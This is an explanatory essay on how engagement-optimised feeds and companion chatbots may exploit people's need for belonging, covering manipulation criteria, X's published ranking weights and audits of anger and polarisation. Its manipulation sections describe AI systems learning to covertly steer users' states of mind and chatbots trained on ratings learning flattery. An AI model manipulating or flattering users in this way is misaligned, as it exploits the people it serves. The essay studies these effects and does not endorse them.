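# How engagement-optimising algorithms exploit the need for attention and belonging

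## Engagement, social needs and manipulation: the basic ideas

Engagement-optimising algorithms choose what to show people, or how to reply to them, so as to get them to click, watch, answer and come back more. Recommender systems, the software behind the feeds of Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, choose and order the items each user sees, usually by predicting how the user will react. People use companion chatbots for friendship, romance or emotional support. Both kinds of system can supply things people want from one another, such as attention, approval and company, and critics argue that a system optimised for activity can come to exploit those wants even if nobody designed it to. Debate about this criticism often confuses what a system's training rewards, what the system does in practice, and how its behaviour affects users. Training a system to increase time spent does not always result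 in a harmful product, and users can also be harmed by products that were not trained this way.

Meltwater's *Digital 2027 Report* (2026) puts the number of social media users at 5.81 billion, though We Are Social, the agency that publishes the series with Meltwater, warns that its counts of "user identities" may not represent unique people. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp each have more than 3 billion users, according to *Meta still has the widest social media reach* (Hutchinson, 2026). In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice, as described in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026).

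### The need to belong

Much of the psychology here goes back to Baumeister and Leary (1995), who argued in *The Need to Belong* that people have a basic drive to form and keep at least a small number of lasting, positive relationships. Freud, Maslow and others had proposed something similar, but mostly without testing it against evidence, which Baumeister and Leary set out to do. Gabriel (2021), in *Reflections on the 25th Anniversary of Baumeister and Leary's Seminal Paper*, reported that the paper had been cited about 22,000 times.

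The need to belong has two parts. People need frequent contact with the same few others, ideally pleasant and at least mostly free of conflict. They also need to believe that this contact is part of a bond in which the other person cares about their welfare and will go on caring. Friendly contact with a series of strangers isn't enough, and neither is a caring relative who is never in touch. Baumeister and Leary thought mutual care was better but perhaps not essential, because the perception of being cared for may be what counts. They were writing about human relationships, but the point is directly relevant to companion chatbots, which are available at any hour and can produce many of the outward signs of lasting concern.

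If belonging is a need and not just a want, people who lack social bonds should suffer in health or adjustment, beyond a passing low mood. The drive to form bonds should also weaken as it is met, so each bond beyond the necessary minimum should bring less satisfaction, and people with few bonds should look hardest for new ones. The hypothesis would be false if many people lived happy, healthy lives in isolation.

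Some of the evidence concerns how easily people form bonds. In the Robbers Cave study, Muzafer Sherif and colleagues randomly assigned boys who had never met to new groups, and the boys quickly developed strong loyalties. When the researchers later merged two hostile groups and gave them shared goals, the boys largely adapted to the merged group as well. Henri Tajfel and colleagues tried to find a grouping too trivial to produce favouritism, but could not. People gave larger rewards to members of their own category even when the category was arbitrary. Another team later got the same result after sorting people by lottery.

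Further evidence is that people are reluctant to let bonds go. Members of training groups that meet for a fixed period plan reunions, few of which take place. Many people keep exchanging Christmas cards with acquaintances they have no other contact with, and hesitate to take a name off the list.

This evidence is uneven. Researchers have replicated the favouritism experiments well, but giving a slightly larger reward to a stranger in one's own category is very different from forming a friendship. Nobody can ethically run experiments on ending serious relationships, so that half of the case rests on observations that have rival explanations. Divorced parents, for instance, stay in touch partly because they have children to raise. Baumeister and Leary concede this but still think the evidence favours them on balance, which seems fair for the general claim that people seek and cling to relationships.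 The evidence gives weaker support to any precise account of how much contact, or what kind, is enough.

Loneliness is the feeling of having too little connection, so a person can enjoy a weekend alone and feel lonely at a crowded party. The sociologist Robert Weiss distinguished social loneliness, which comes from too little contact, from emotional loneliness, which comes from a lack of close relationships. Tests of his distinction gave mixed results, which Baumeister and Leary thought was because people have a single need for regular contact with those they feel connected to. The Gallup survey fits this reasonably well. Gault reports that loneliness was more common among young people who often communicated online with strangers or online-only friends than among those who often communicated with family or friends they knew in person. A survey of this kind cannot show whether the loneliness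 or the pattern of communication came first.

Attention and approval matter largely because they lead to bonds. Baumeister and Leary call approval a prerequisite for forming and keeping relationships, and they suggest that, for a similar reason, people prefer achievements that others recognise. Attention comes even earlier, because people cannot befriend someone they have not noticed. On this reading, a reply or a compliment is pleasant partly because it suggests that acceptance may follow, though it may not. Baumeister and Leary argue that contact with strangers appeals mainly as a possible first step towards a lasting relationship, and a feed can supply such contact endlessly.

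### Engagement, and why firms measure it

Engagement is measured user activity that a system uses as a target. Cooper and Arnao of Georgetown University's Knight-Georgetown Institute list clicks, likes, comments, reposts and watch time among its forms on social media. For a chatbot, the natural equivalents are replies, conversation length and return visits.

A free feed earns its money from advertisers, who pay for users' attention. Firms cannot observe attention directly, but clicks and viewing time track it well, so more engagement means more advertising to sell. Some firms also survey users about what they value, but few people respond, whereas everyone who opens the app produces engagement data. Cooper and Arnao give this as the reason platforms rely so heavily on engagement data.

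Cooper and Arnao also blame weak competition. People stay where their friends are, even if they would prefer a rival's design, so a dominant platform can neglect their experience without losing them. TikTok is an awkward case for this argument because it broke into the market against very large incumbents, and YouTube and Instagram responded with similar feeds, which also maximise predicted engagement. They see this as more of the same problem, but it might equally suggest that competition alone would not solve it.

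Subscription firms have a different reason to care about engagement, because their income depends on renewals. A customer who has stopped opening the app is likely to cancel, so a drop in return visits is a useful early warning. Time spent is a more doubtful goal for them. At a flat monthly fee, a chatbot company earns the same from someone who talks for ten minutes a day as from someone who talks for four hours, and spends more on computing to serve the second. The incentive to keep people attached to a product therefore differs somewhat from an incentive to maximise the time they spend on it.

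### What people do, what they ask for and what they enjoy

Optimising for engagement assumes that people's behaviour shows what they want. Economists call wants inferred from choices "revealed preferences" and wants that people report when asked "stated preferences". Cooper and Arnao illustrate how the two can differ with a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips. The host assumes the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest had been hoping to eat better.

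What people say they want is not always what they actually want. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, point out that people misreport their preferences and that the wording of a question can sway the answer. Choices are also imperfect evidence, because people can only choose from what is on offer. Ashton and Franklin propose also considering what people think of their own preferences. For example, someone can enjoy a film but wish they did not, which is roughly what people mean by a guilty pleasure.

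The psychology of reward distinguishes wanting, the drive to seek an experience, from liking, the pleasure it gives. A smoker may crave the tenth cigarette of the day as strongly as the first but hardly enjoy it. The party guest, by contrast, may have enjoyed the chips. Engagement data record wanting far better than liking, so use can rise even if people enjoy a product less. One trial of repeated chatbot use measured the two separately.

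### What counts as manipulation

Manipulation is, roughly, influence that bypasses a person's judgement, usually covertly, and serves the influencer's goal. Applying that idea to software takes more care. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) identify four criteria that definitions draw on: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They do not claim that all four are required. In one of their examples, a recommender system steers a viewer into a long video series, and the viewer keeps watching because stopping would seem to waste the hours already spent.

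The system has an incentive if the behaviour increases its reward in training, as it does here if the reward is watch time. Carroll and colleagues define this precisely with a causal influence diagram, which maps what affects what. The system has an incentive to change a user's state of mind if a path runs from its action, through that state of mind, to its reward. The time horizon also matters, because no system can addict someone with a single recommendation. A system that maximises the sum of many future rewards can gain by changing the user today so that they click more readily next month.

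An incentive does not guarantee the behaviour, because training may never produce it. Carroll and colleagues therefore use a second criterion, intent. A system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will affect some objective. They state that this makes no claim about minds and does not excuse designers.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. A viewer, for example, probably has no idea why the next episode appeared. Covertness looks more like a common feature of manipulation than a requirement. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation likely requires some of it, because someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. But in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) point to guilt trips, which can work even on someone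 who sees what is going on. A guilt trip also isn't coercion under the definition Carroll and colleagues cite, in which the coercer leaves only one acceptable option, because the target can still walk away and merely feel bad about it.

Judging whether an influence harmed someone requires asking whether they would have been better off without it. For a feed, it is hard to say which alternative to use for comparison. Posts in chronological order, a competitor's feed and no feed at all each give a different answer. Some influence that bypasses deliberation also has good effects. Making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations, mostly through inertia, and people disagree about whether this is manipulation.

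Intent is the most difficult criterion for manipulation. Formal tests for it depend on whether the system had alternatives, whether it foresaw the result, and whether the result served its goals. Applying them requires knowing how the system represents the world and what it values, which nobody can simply read off a trained neural network. But without the criterion, a system that tries actions at random would count as manipulative whenever it did something manipulative by accident. Carroll and colleagues suggest checking whether a system adapts to changing circumstances in ways that preserve its influence over the person.

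*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) proposes that a court could instead look to the designers' intentions or, as in negligence, to effects that were foreseeable. Foreseeability is probably the more useful standard for feeds and chatbots, because it depends on what a company should have known, which its records can help to settle, and does not require a theory of what a neural network intends.

Much of this worry may be misplaced. A business can serve a need without exploiting it, as restaurants do with hunger. A lonely person who knows they are talking to a chatbot and feels better for it seems to have received a service. Influence is not wrong in itself either. Carroll and colleagues give the example of software that orders maths exercises so that students learn more, where the purpose is to change what students believe. Ashton and Franklin likewise insist that some changes in preference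 are welcome. For example, one of them dislikes mushrooms but would be glad to like them.

The argument refutes the view that meeting a social need by machine is manipulative in itself. It does not show that any particular product is free of manipulation. We cannot tell from heavy use whether a product serves a need or exploits it, since people return to bad habits as well as to good friends. Ashton and Franklin would settle the question by asking users whether they welcome how the product has changed them. This is sensible, though as they admit, a system might alter those attitudes too.

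### How a system comes to exploit a need

In the most familiar case, a designer deliberately builds a feature that exploits a weakness in users. Researchers call such features deceptive design, or dark patterns. A standard example is a subscription that takes one click to start but is hard to cancel. The designer understood the weakness and chose to use it, so the question of machine intent does not arise.

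Company testing can produce the same result with less understanding. A firm shows different versions of a product to different groups of users and keeps the version that gets the most engagement. That version may win because it makes people anxious about missing out, even if nobody at the firm knows this. Carroll and colleagues note that repeated retraining and tuning might also select for long-term manipulation if the firm keeps whichever settings earn the most over time, even when each model predicts only short-term reactions.

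Training can lead a system to exploit this weakness without anyone intending it. A recommender system trained on clicks may learn that posts which provoke anger get more of them, and so rank those posts higher. Carroll and colleagues regard the spread of angry posts and clickbait as consistent with this, and observe that platforms have had to add explicit rules to demote such material. They also allow that supply and demand explain part of the spread. Training chatbots on human ratings creates a similar problem, because it reinforces whatever wins approval, including flattery or false confidence. A language model can also acquire manipulative habits without any such incentive, by imitating the novels and web pages in its training data.

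Real products combine deliberate design, testing and training. A designer adds a button for showing approval, the firm runs tests to decide where to put it, and a model is then trained on the presses. The distinction still affects how problems can be found and fixed. Anyone can find a deliberately obstructive cancellation page by trying to cancel, and the firm can remove it quickly. Finding out what was selected through testing or what a model learned requires experiment records or access to the model, and fixing it may require changing what the system is optimised for. Carroll and colleagues point out that platforms rarely let outsiders study their systems in this way, and have an obvious reason not to, since proof of manipulation would hurt the company.

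## How a feed is trained to predict and rank what people react to

Most large social media platforms record what each user does, gather posts that might interest that user, estimate how they would react to each one, and combine the estimates into a score that sets the order of the feed. The user's reactions then become training data. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Narayanan, 2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that the similarities between platforms far outweigh the differences.

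Engagement suits this design because it provides data for every ranking decision. Each post on the screen gets some kind of reaction, even if the user only scrolls past it. Executives may care about revenue or whether users will still be around next year, but software can't use those goals alone to decide which post to show a particular person first at a given moment.

### From a log of behaviour to a prediction

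The log contains explicit feedback, such as a thumbs-up or a survey answer, and implicit feedback, which is a by-product of use, such as finishing a video or lingering on a photo. There is far more implicit feedback. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of more than half a million videos, if the videos are 20 seconds long and half of them are skipped. YouTube's researchers explained in 2016 that they trained their model on what people watched rather than on thumbs or surveys because they had orders of magnitude more viewing data.

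The drawback is that implicit feedback often captures quick, automatic reactions. In Narayanan's example, a TikTok user swipes past a doctor's reminder about flu shots because the doctor doesn't look like a stereotypical doctor, then dwells on an angry video and later regrets it. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) says of engagement in general that a long comment is a much clearer sign of what someone wants than passive scrolling is.

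No platform can score every post for every user in the time it takes an app to open, so the system first gathers a smaller set of candidates. X (2026), formerly Twitter, describes this step in the documentation for its "For You" feed. Some candidates are recent posts from accounts the user follows. To find others, one neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, and a second does the same for each post. The system multiplies the user's list by each post's list entry by entry, adds up the results, and retrieves the posts with the highest totals. It also discards posts that are too old, already seen, or from blocked accounts. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code, a typical request gathers a few thousand candidates and ends with 35 posts in the feed.

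A second model then predicts how the user would react to each candidate, essentially from how similar users reacted to similar posts. Users are considered similar largely because they engaged with many of the same posts, and posts largely because many of the same people engaged with them. X uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, which takes in the user's engagement history and produces a separate probability for each possible reaction. X's documentation from May 2026 lists 15 reactions, including liking, replying, following the author and reporting the post. JOPR counted about sixty predictions in the August code.

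These predictions are not very accurate for any one person. Narayanan puts the chance that a user engages with a recommended post at under 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. The predictions are much better in aggregate, which is enough for a business. Raising the rate from 1% to 1.1% produces a tenth more engagement across the platform, even though the system is still wrong about nearly every post.

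### How the score sets the order

The ranking objective combines the predictions into one number:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of each reaction)

Suppose post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment, while post B has a 4% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a comment. If likes and comments count equally, A scores 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 and B scores 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.09, so A ranks first. If a comment counts 15 times as much as a like, A scores 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25 and B scores 0.04 + 0.75 = 0.79, so B ranks first. B ranks first whenever a comment counts for more than 1.5 likes.

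The posts and the user are the same in both calculations. The probabilities come from data, but people at the company choose the weights, and a fairly small change in them can reorder the feed. A 5% chance of a comment also adds the same amount to Post B's score whether the post is a friend's news that attracts congratulations or a provocation that attracts insults.

Platforms then adjust the order. To stop one prolific account from filling the screen, X keeps an author's first post at its full score but reduces the second to 62.5%, the third to 43.75%, and later posts further, to a minimum of 25%. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75% of their score. X can also lift a little-seen post by a small author to around fifteenth place to give it a chance to find an audience.

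The user's reactions go back into the log and change the feed at two speeds. X's model takes recent behaviour as an input, so a user who starts watching different things should soon see different posts. Retraining is slower, but it changes how the model responds to everyone. Both depend on the log, which is biased. People pay more attention to whatever is at the top, so engineers have to separate a post's appeal from the effect of its position. The log also contains no reactions to posts that the system never showed, so platforms include some unfamiliar material to see how users react. Narayanan singles out TikTok for how much it does this.

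Creators also adapt to the ranking. If it gives comments a high weight, people who need an audience have a reason to write posts that attract comments, and those posts then join the pool that the algorithm ranks. This makes it hard to divide responsibility for a bad feed between the algorithm and its users. Narayanan thinks researchers are not close to explaining these feedback loops, partly because they lack access to the platforms.

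### Testing changes on users

Companies use A/B tests to decide questions such as how many likes a comment is worth, because no theory provides the answer. They give a change to a random group of users, leave a control group on the old version, and compare, for example, how many people in each group open the app on a given day. Algorithms called contextual bandits automate part of this work.

Running many such tests selects for whatever raises the chosen metric. Moehring and colleagues report that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage, which adds to the pressure to keep any change that raises the metric.

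In early 2021, Narayanan recounts, Facebook surveyed users about which posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world" and trained models to tell them apart. Posts with higher reach were more likely to be bad for the world, so Facebook wanted to rank bad posts lower. Its first successful model suppressed objectionable material, but the test showed that people also opened the app less often. Facebook decided how much of that drop it would accept and deployed a weaker version.

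A/B tests can also protect users. If a feed is gripping but leaves people feeling bad afterwards, some of them will not open it the next day, and Narayanan thinks companies are pretty good at catching this. Slower effects are much harder to catch. Someone may realise after six months that an app has done nothing for them, but by then the company has made many changes, and few tests run long enough to show which one was responsible. Facebook did run one long test, which found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. A test of a few weeks would have led the company to choose the wrong version, even if engagement was all it cared about.

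Effects that spread between people are even harder to measure, because an A/B test assumes that each user's behaviour is independent. Suppose a new ranking leads people to write to their friends less. Some of those friends will be in the control group and will also receive fewer messages, so the difference between the two groups will understate the ranking's effect.

In an independent experiment on X, switching users from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one increased their engagement. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users to one of the two feeds for seven weeks in 2023.

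### What Facebook, TikTok and X have rewarded

In 2010 Facebook ranked posts with a formula its engineers had written by hand. It multiplied the user's closeness to the poster by a weight for the type of post, and favoured newer items. Facebook later replaced this with machine learning, and in 2018 it introduced an objective called "meaningful social interactions", which it said would show people more from friends and family and less from media and brands. Narayanan reconstructed how this worked from the company's public descriptions and internal documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen. The system predicted the probability of each type of interaction, multiplied each probability by a weight, added the results, and adjusted the total for the user's closeness to the poster.

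A reshare counted 30 times as much as a like. The following year Facebook realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5. The weight on comments stayed high, so a comment counted far more than any other interaction. Narayanan suspects that this second attempt also backfired, because divisive posts reliably draw comments, but says nobody can be sure without more internal documents.

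The stated aim of the 2018 change was close to what people need from one another, but the formula was a cruder measure, since a long argument with a stranger also produces comments. The adjustment for closeness looks like an attempt to deal with this. As Narayanan observes, if friends' posts were the most engaging, the model would have learned that without help, so the company was apparently overriding its own engagement predictions, hoping users would be more satisfied later.

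Much less is public about TikTok. According to Cooper and Arnao, its system mainly aims to keep people in the app for longer and to keep them coming back. It ranks videos by estimating how likely each user is to watch, like and comment. TikTok's documentation describes watching a video to the end as a strong signal. Narayanan sees indirect evidence of this in how videos under 15 seconds, which are easier to finish, continued to dominate even after TikTok lifted its limit on length. That evidence is suggestive at best, because people may simply like short videos.

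YouTube optimised for clicks until 2012, and misleading or sexualised thumbnails became ubiquitous. It then switched to expected watch time, so a video that people clicked on and then abandoned scored very low. This fixed the thumbnail problem, but it also meant that YouTube was now trying to maximise how long people watched.

X has published the most about how its feed ranks posts. In 2023, when it was still called Twitter, it became the first major platform to release its engagement formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists a weight of 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply, and 75 for a reply that the original author engages with, which is 150 times the weight of a like.

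On 13 August 2026 X released a much fuller version, including the weights its live system uses. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), reports these among others:

| Predicted reaction | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply, quote, or send by direct message | 5 each |
| Copy the link | 20 |
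| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Choose "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

Each weight multiplies the probability that this particular viewer will react in a given way, not the number of people who already have. Many readers instead concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and X added a note to the code the next day to correct them. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so at average rates the report term subtracts less than half of what the like term adds. Reports have a large negative weight so that such a rare reaction can affect the ranking at all.

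A small weight can also mislead, because the number it multiplies may be large. JOPR found that each predicted second of viewing has a weight of only 0.004. If the predictions enter the formula as plain seconds, ten predicted seconds add 0.04, the same as an 8% chance of a like, which is high for most feeds. JOPR warns that the model may rescale its predictions first, so the true contribution is uncertain. Still, users who never press anything give the system data through how long they view each post.

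The weight most relevant to belonging was added recently. In July 2026 X's Nikita Bier announced a boost for posts between people who follow each other. Friends had been appearing less in people's replies, and the reply section had come to feel like a battleground among strangers, according to Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*. The August code appears to contain this change. For an original post by someone the user follows and who follows them back, the weight on a reply rises from 5 to 20, so a 4% chance of a reply adds 0.8 to the score instead of 0.2.

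It would be unfair to call X's change exploitation, because it plausibly gives users more frequent contact with the same few people, which is half of what Baumeister and Leary think everyone needs. But the boost applies only to the predicted reply, so a friend whose posts the user reads but never answers gains almost nothing from it. The change serves users' interest in their friends mainly where that overlaps with X's interest in replies.

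### Acting on loneliness without measuring it

None of these formulas contains a term for loneliness or insecurity. Social media companies have hired hundreds of psychologists, but Narayanan says they mainly help design the apps, and that very little human insight about what makes a good recommendation goes into the ranking. A feed can still respond to a user's state of mind, because the ranking only needs behaviour that tends to accompany that state.

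An older method shows how an algorithm can learn people's tastes from their behaviour. In 2006 Netflix released 100 million film ratings and offered a million dollars for the best improvement to its recommendations. The top entrants all used matrix factorisation. They began with a table of users and films, mostly blank because nobody has seen most films. The algorithm gave each film a set of scores on unnamed attributes and each user a set of tastes for those attributes. It adjusted both until multiplying each taste by the matching score and adding the results roughly reproduced the known ratings. The same calculation then predicted the missing ones. One attribute might correspond to comedy, even though the algorithm had no genre labels. Social media platforms have too many posts for this exact method, but the lists of numbers they now use to represent users and posts also come from patterns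 of behaviour and have no labels.

Personal traits can emerge in the same way. Some Black Netflix users complained that the service was showing them thumbnails of minor Black characters, apparently to match their race. Netflix replied that it does not ask users their race. Narayanan points out that both could be right, since viewing habits partly reflect race and the system could have picked up a proxy for race from those habits alone.

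Suppose that people who scroll after midnight and keep returning to an old friend's profile are lonelier than average, and that they comment on 6% of the posts they see about being left out, compared with 1% for everyone else. If a comment has a weight of 15, the likelihood of a comment adds 0.90 points to such a post's score for the first group and 0.15 for everyone else. The post will therefore rank higher in the feeds of people who are probably lonely, although the system has only matched one pattern of behaviour to another.

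Two posts that are equally likely to get a comment from a user get the same score, even if one could lead the user to a support group and the other to an evening of feeling worse. The same mechanism also does a lot of good. Narayanan credits TikTok with finding videos about restaurants in Princeton, a town too small to support its own food account, by combining an interest in the town with an interest in food.

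By this argument, a feed could single out lonely people in this way. The Netflix case is an anecdote about race, and loneliness may be harder to infer because it comes and goes, while race is fairly stable. But the system doesn't have to identify lonely individuals reliably, because a modest correlation across millions of users is enough to change what lonely people see on average.

### What outsiders cannot see

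Checking whether a real feed does this would require the trained model and the behaviour it learned from. Twitter's 2023 release left out key parameters, model weights and the data, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. The 2026 release is far better, and X's Keith Coleman said that people can run the ranker themselves, as quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. But they run it on synthetic data with scaled-down settings. *What's missing*, an anonymous list of what the release omits, includes the live model's trained weights, the way X builds each user's action history, and the advertising auction. Outsiders also have to take X's word that its servers run the code it published.

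Even a feed's complete code would not show how it affects people. Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but the Knight First Amendment Institute explains that the posts' reach might have grown by more or less than that, depending on the user and the post. Only Twitter could know the actual effect, if it had tested for it. Companies rarely publish such results. As of 2023, Narayanan knew of only two published studies in which a major platform had examined the effects of its own algorithms.

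## What engagement ranking favours, and whether users want it

Outside researchers can audit a feed without the platform's help by recording the posts it shows someone and comparing them with the most recent posts from the accounts that person follows. The most detailed audits concern politics on X, so there is much better evidence on anger and group loyalty than on loneliness.

### What people learn from most readily

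The audits matter partly because they test an argument about social learning. People learn a great deal by watching others, and they are biased towards information that is prestigious, in-group, moral or emotional ("PRIME"). *Algorithm-mediated social learning in online social networks* (Brady, Lindstrom and colleagues, 2023) argues that feeds exploit these biases to hold people's attention, and so supply far more PRIME information than is useful.

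The biases make sense. Brady explains in Scientific American's *Social Media Algorithms Warp How People Learn from Each Other* that copying successful people is an efficient way to learn, and that noticing who breaks moral rules helps a community punish them and keep cooperating. The in-group bias resembles the favouritism in Tajfel's experiments, and anyone who needs a group's acceptance has good reason to keep track of what the group thinks.

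A feed makes these biases less useful. People can fake prestige online, so a large following is a poor guide to who is worth copying. Brady also warns of false polarisation, in which people who see mainly extreme views overestimate how far apart the two political sides are. People may also learn from likes to post more of this material.

Users may see angry posts because of the accounts they choose to follow, rather than because of the ranking. Someone who follows angry accounts will see angry posts under any ranking. Early studies found that emotional posts attract more engagement, but they didn't control for whom users followed, so they couldn't show that ranking increased exposure to these posts. Even if ranking does show users more angry posts, they might prefer those posts and have no other way to ask for them.

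### An audit of Twitter's timeline

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tried to separate these explanations. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets from their engagement-ranked timeline and covered the page meanwhile so they could not read ahead. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each participant followed.

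Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they said which emotions the author expressed, which emotions they felt themselves, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. For political tweets, they also rated the tweet's leaning, whether it was hostile to a political out-group, and how it made them feel about their own side and the other. GPT-4 labelled the tweets separately, with similar results.

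The table shows the main differences, expressed in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely ratings vary. A positive number means the measure was higher in the ranked timeline than in the chronological one.

| Outcome | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|
| Author's anger | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 |
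| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average tweet in the ranked timeline would be angrier than about 68% of tweets in the chronological one. The effects on readers were smaller, and readers rated them straight after each tweet, so they may not last.

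Milli and colleagues predicted that the ranked timeline would leave readers happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their algorithms keep users coming back. Readers instead reported more of all four emotions in the survey, including both happiness and anger. Narayanan may therefore slightly overestimate how well A/B tests catch feeds that leave people feeling bad, although mild irritation might not stop anyone from opening the app the next day.

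Twitter's own tests had shown people spent more time on the site with the ranked timeline. Yet participants only slightly preferred its tweets overall, and they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological timeline. At least for politics, what kept people on Twitter seems to have differed from what they said they wanted. The difference is modest, however, and nobody showed that the angry political tweets kept people there.

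The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. Rating twenty tweets one at a time may encourage more high-minded answers than people would give while scrolling.

### Ranking by what users say they want

Milli and colleagues used the same ratings to simulate a timeline based on stated preferences. They scored each of a user's roughly twenty tweets 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not, then kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. This timeline was happier than Twitter's and less angry, sad and anxious. It was also less partisan and less hostile.

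The timeline was less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Readers apparently wanted less abuse of their own side but did not strongly object to abuse of their opponents. Their feelings about either side did not differ significantly between this timeline and Twitter's.

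Here the in-group bias appeared in people's considered answers, which fits poorly with the idea that algorithms exploit an automatic bias. An earlier study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, which defined groups by race or religion, found the opposite pattern, in which engagement ranking increased in-group content and stated preferences reduced it. Political loyalty may be more deliberate than loyalty to a race or religion, which could explain the difference.

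The result also depends on a very small pool of tweets, about half of which Twitter's algorithm had selected. Users might welcome civil posts from the other side if they had more to choose from. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without out-group hostility, the timeline contained much less hostility and did not show readers more from their own side. Many tweets had tied scores, so the timeline could be made less hostile without overriding anyone's stated wishes.

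### Reordering feeds on X

An audit can show that people see more hostile posts, but an experiment is needed to show how those posts affect them. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues ran one on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025). Their browser extension reordered each participant's feed before it appeared on the screen, so they did not need X's cooperation.

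A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity, social distrust and support for undemocratic practices. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. Participants saw their ordinary feeds for three days. For the next week, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their normal order. In total, 1,256 people completed the study.

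Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. In short surveys inside the feed, ratings of anger moved by about 5 points out of 100 in the expected directions, and ratings of sadness by about 4. The final survey showed no significant effect on emotions.

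Piccardi and colleagues equate the change in warmth with at least three years of the long-term rise in US partisan animosity, but it was only about 2 points on a 100-point scale, measured the day after the experiment ended. Still, the change took only a week, and 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

Reordering the feed had no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. Hostile posts drew no more engagement than other political posts, though political posts drew more than non-political ones. This suggests that X could show less hostility with little loss of engagement. Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* also reports a small reduction in polarisation from alternative rankings.

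The study was too small to settle the commercial question. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts had a repost rate of 0.46%, against 0.74% in the control group. That difference could easily be chance, but if it is real, it is a drop of more than a third. Platforms test on far more people and care about much smaller changes.

### How the most active users steer a ranking

A ranking can also promote extreme material because of who engages with it. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, built a small news site to study this. Each participant saw ten articles about the same event, from outlets ranging from the far left to the far right. They clicked on one and reported whether they would like or share it.

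In a first experiment with 432 people, about half of those with extreme views said they would like or share the article they opened, compared with 30% to 40% of moderates and centrists. The researchers then had 1,534 people use rankings that changed in response to what earlier participants did. In one version, everyone shared a single ranking, and each click added 1 point to an article's popularity. In the other, a like or share added another 100 points, and left, centre and right users each had a ranking based only on their own group's activity.

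Suppose a ranking algorithm gives an article 1 point for each click and another 100 if the user also likes or shares it. If half of extreme users like or share what they click, compared with 35% of moderates, each click is worth an average of 51 points from an extreme user and 36 from a moderate. The articles that extreme users prefer then rise in the ranking, which brings those articles still more clicks.

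Users clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side when rankings were personalised and rewarded engagement, largely at the expense of centrist news. Centrist users' clicks did not change significantly. A moderate user can therefore see more extreme material without having shown any particular attraction to it, because the ranking gives more weight to the people who react most. This is a fault in the ranking, but not quite what Brady and colleagues mean by exploiting a bias.

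D'Ignazi and colleagues used a very large bonus, 100 points, and their experiment changed personalisation and the bonus together. Only their simulations varied the two separately, and in those personalisation had the stronger effect on polarisation. The experiment also measured clicks rather than opinions, on a site where participants had to click on something.

### The newest audits

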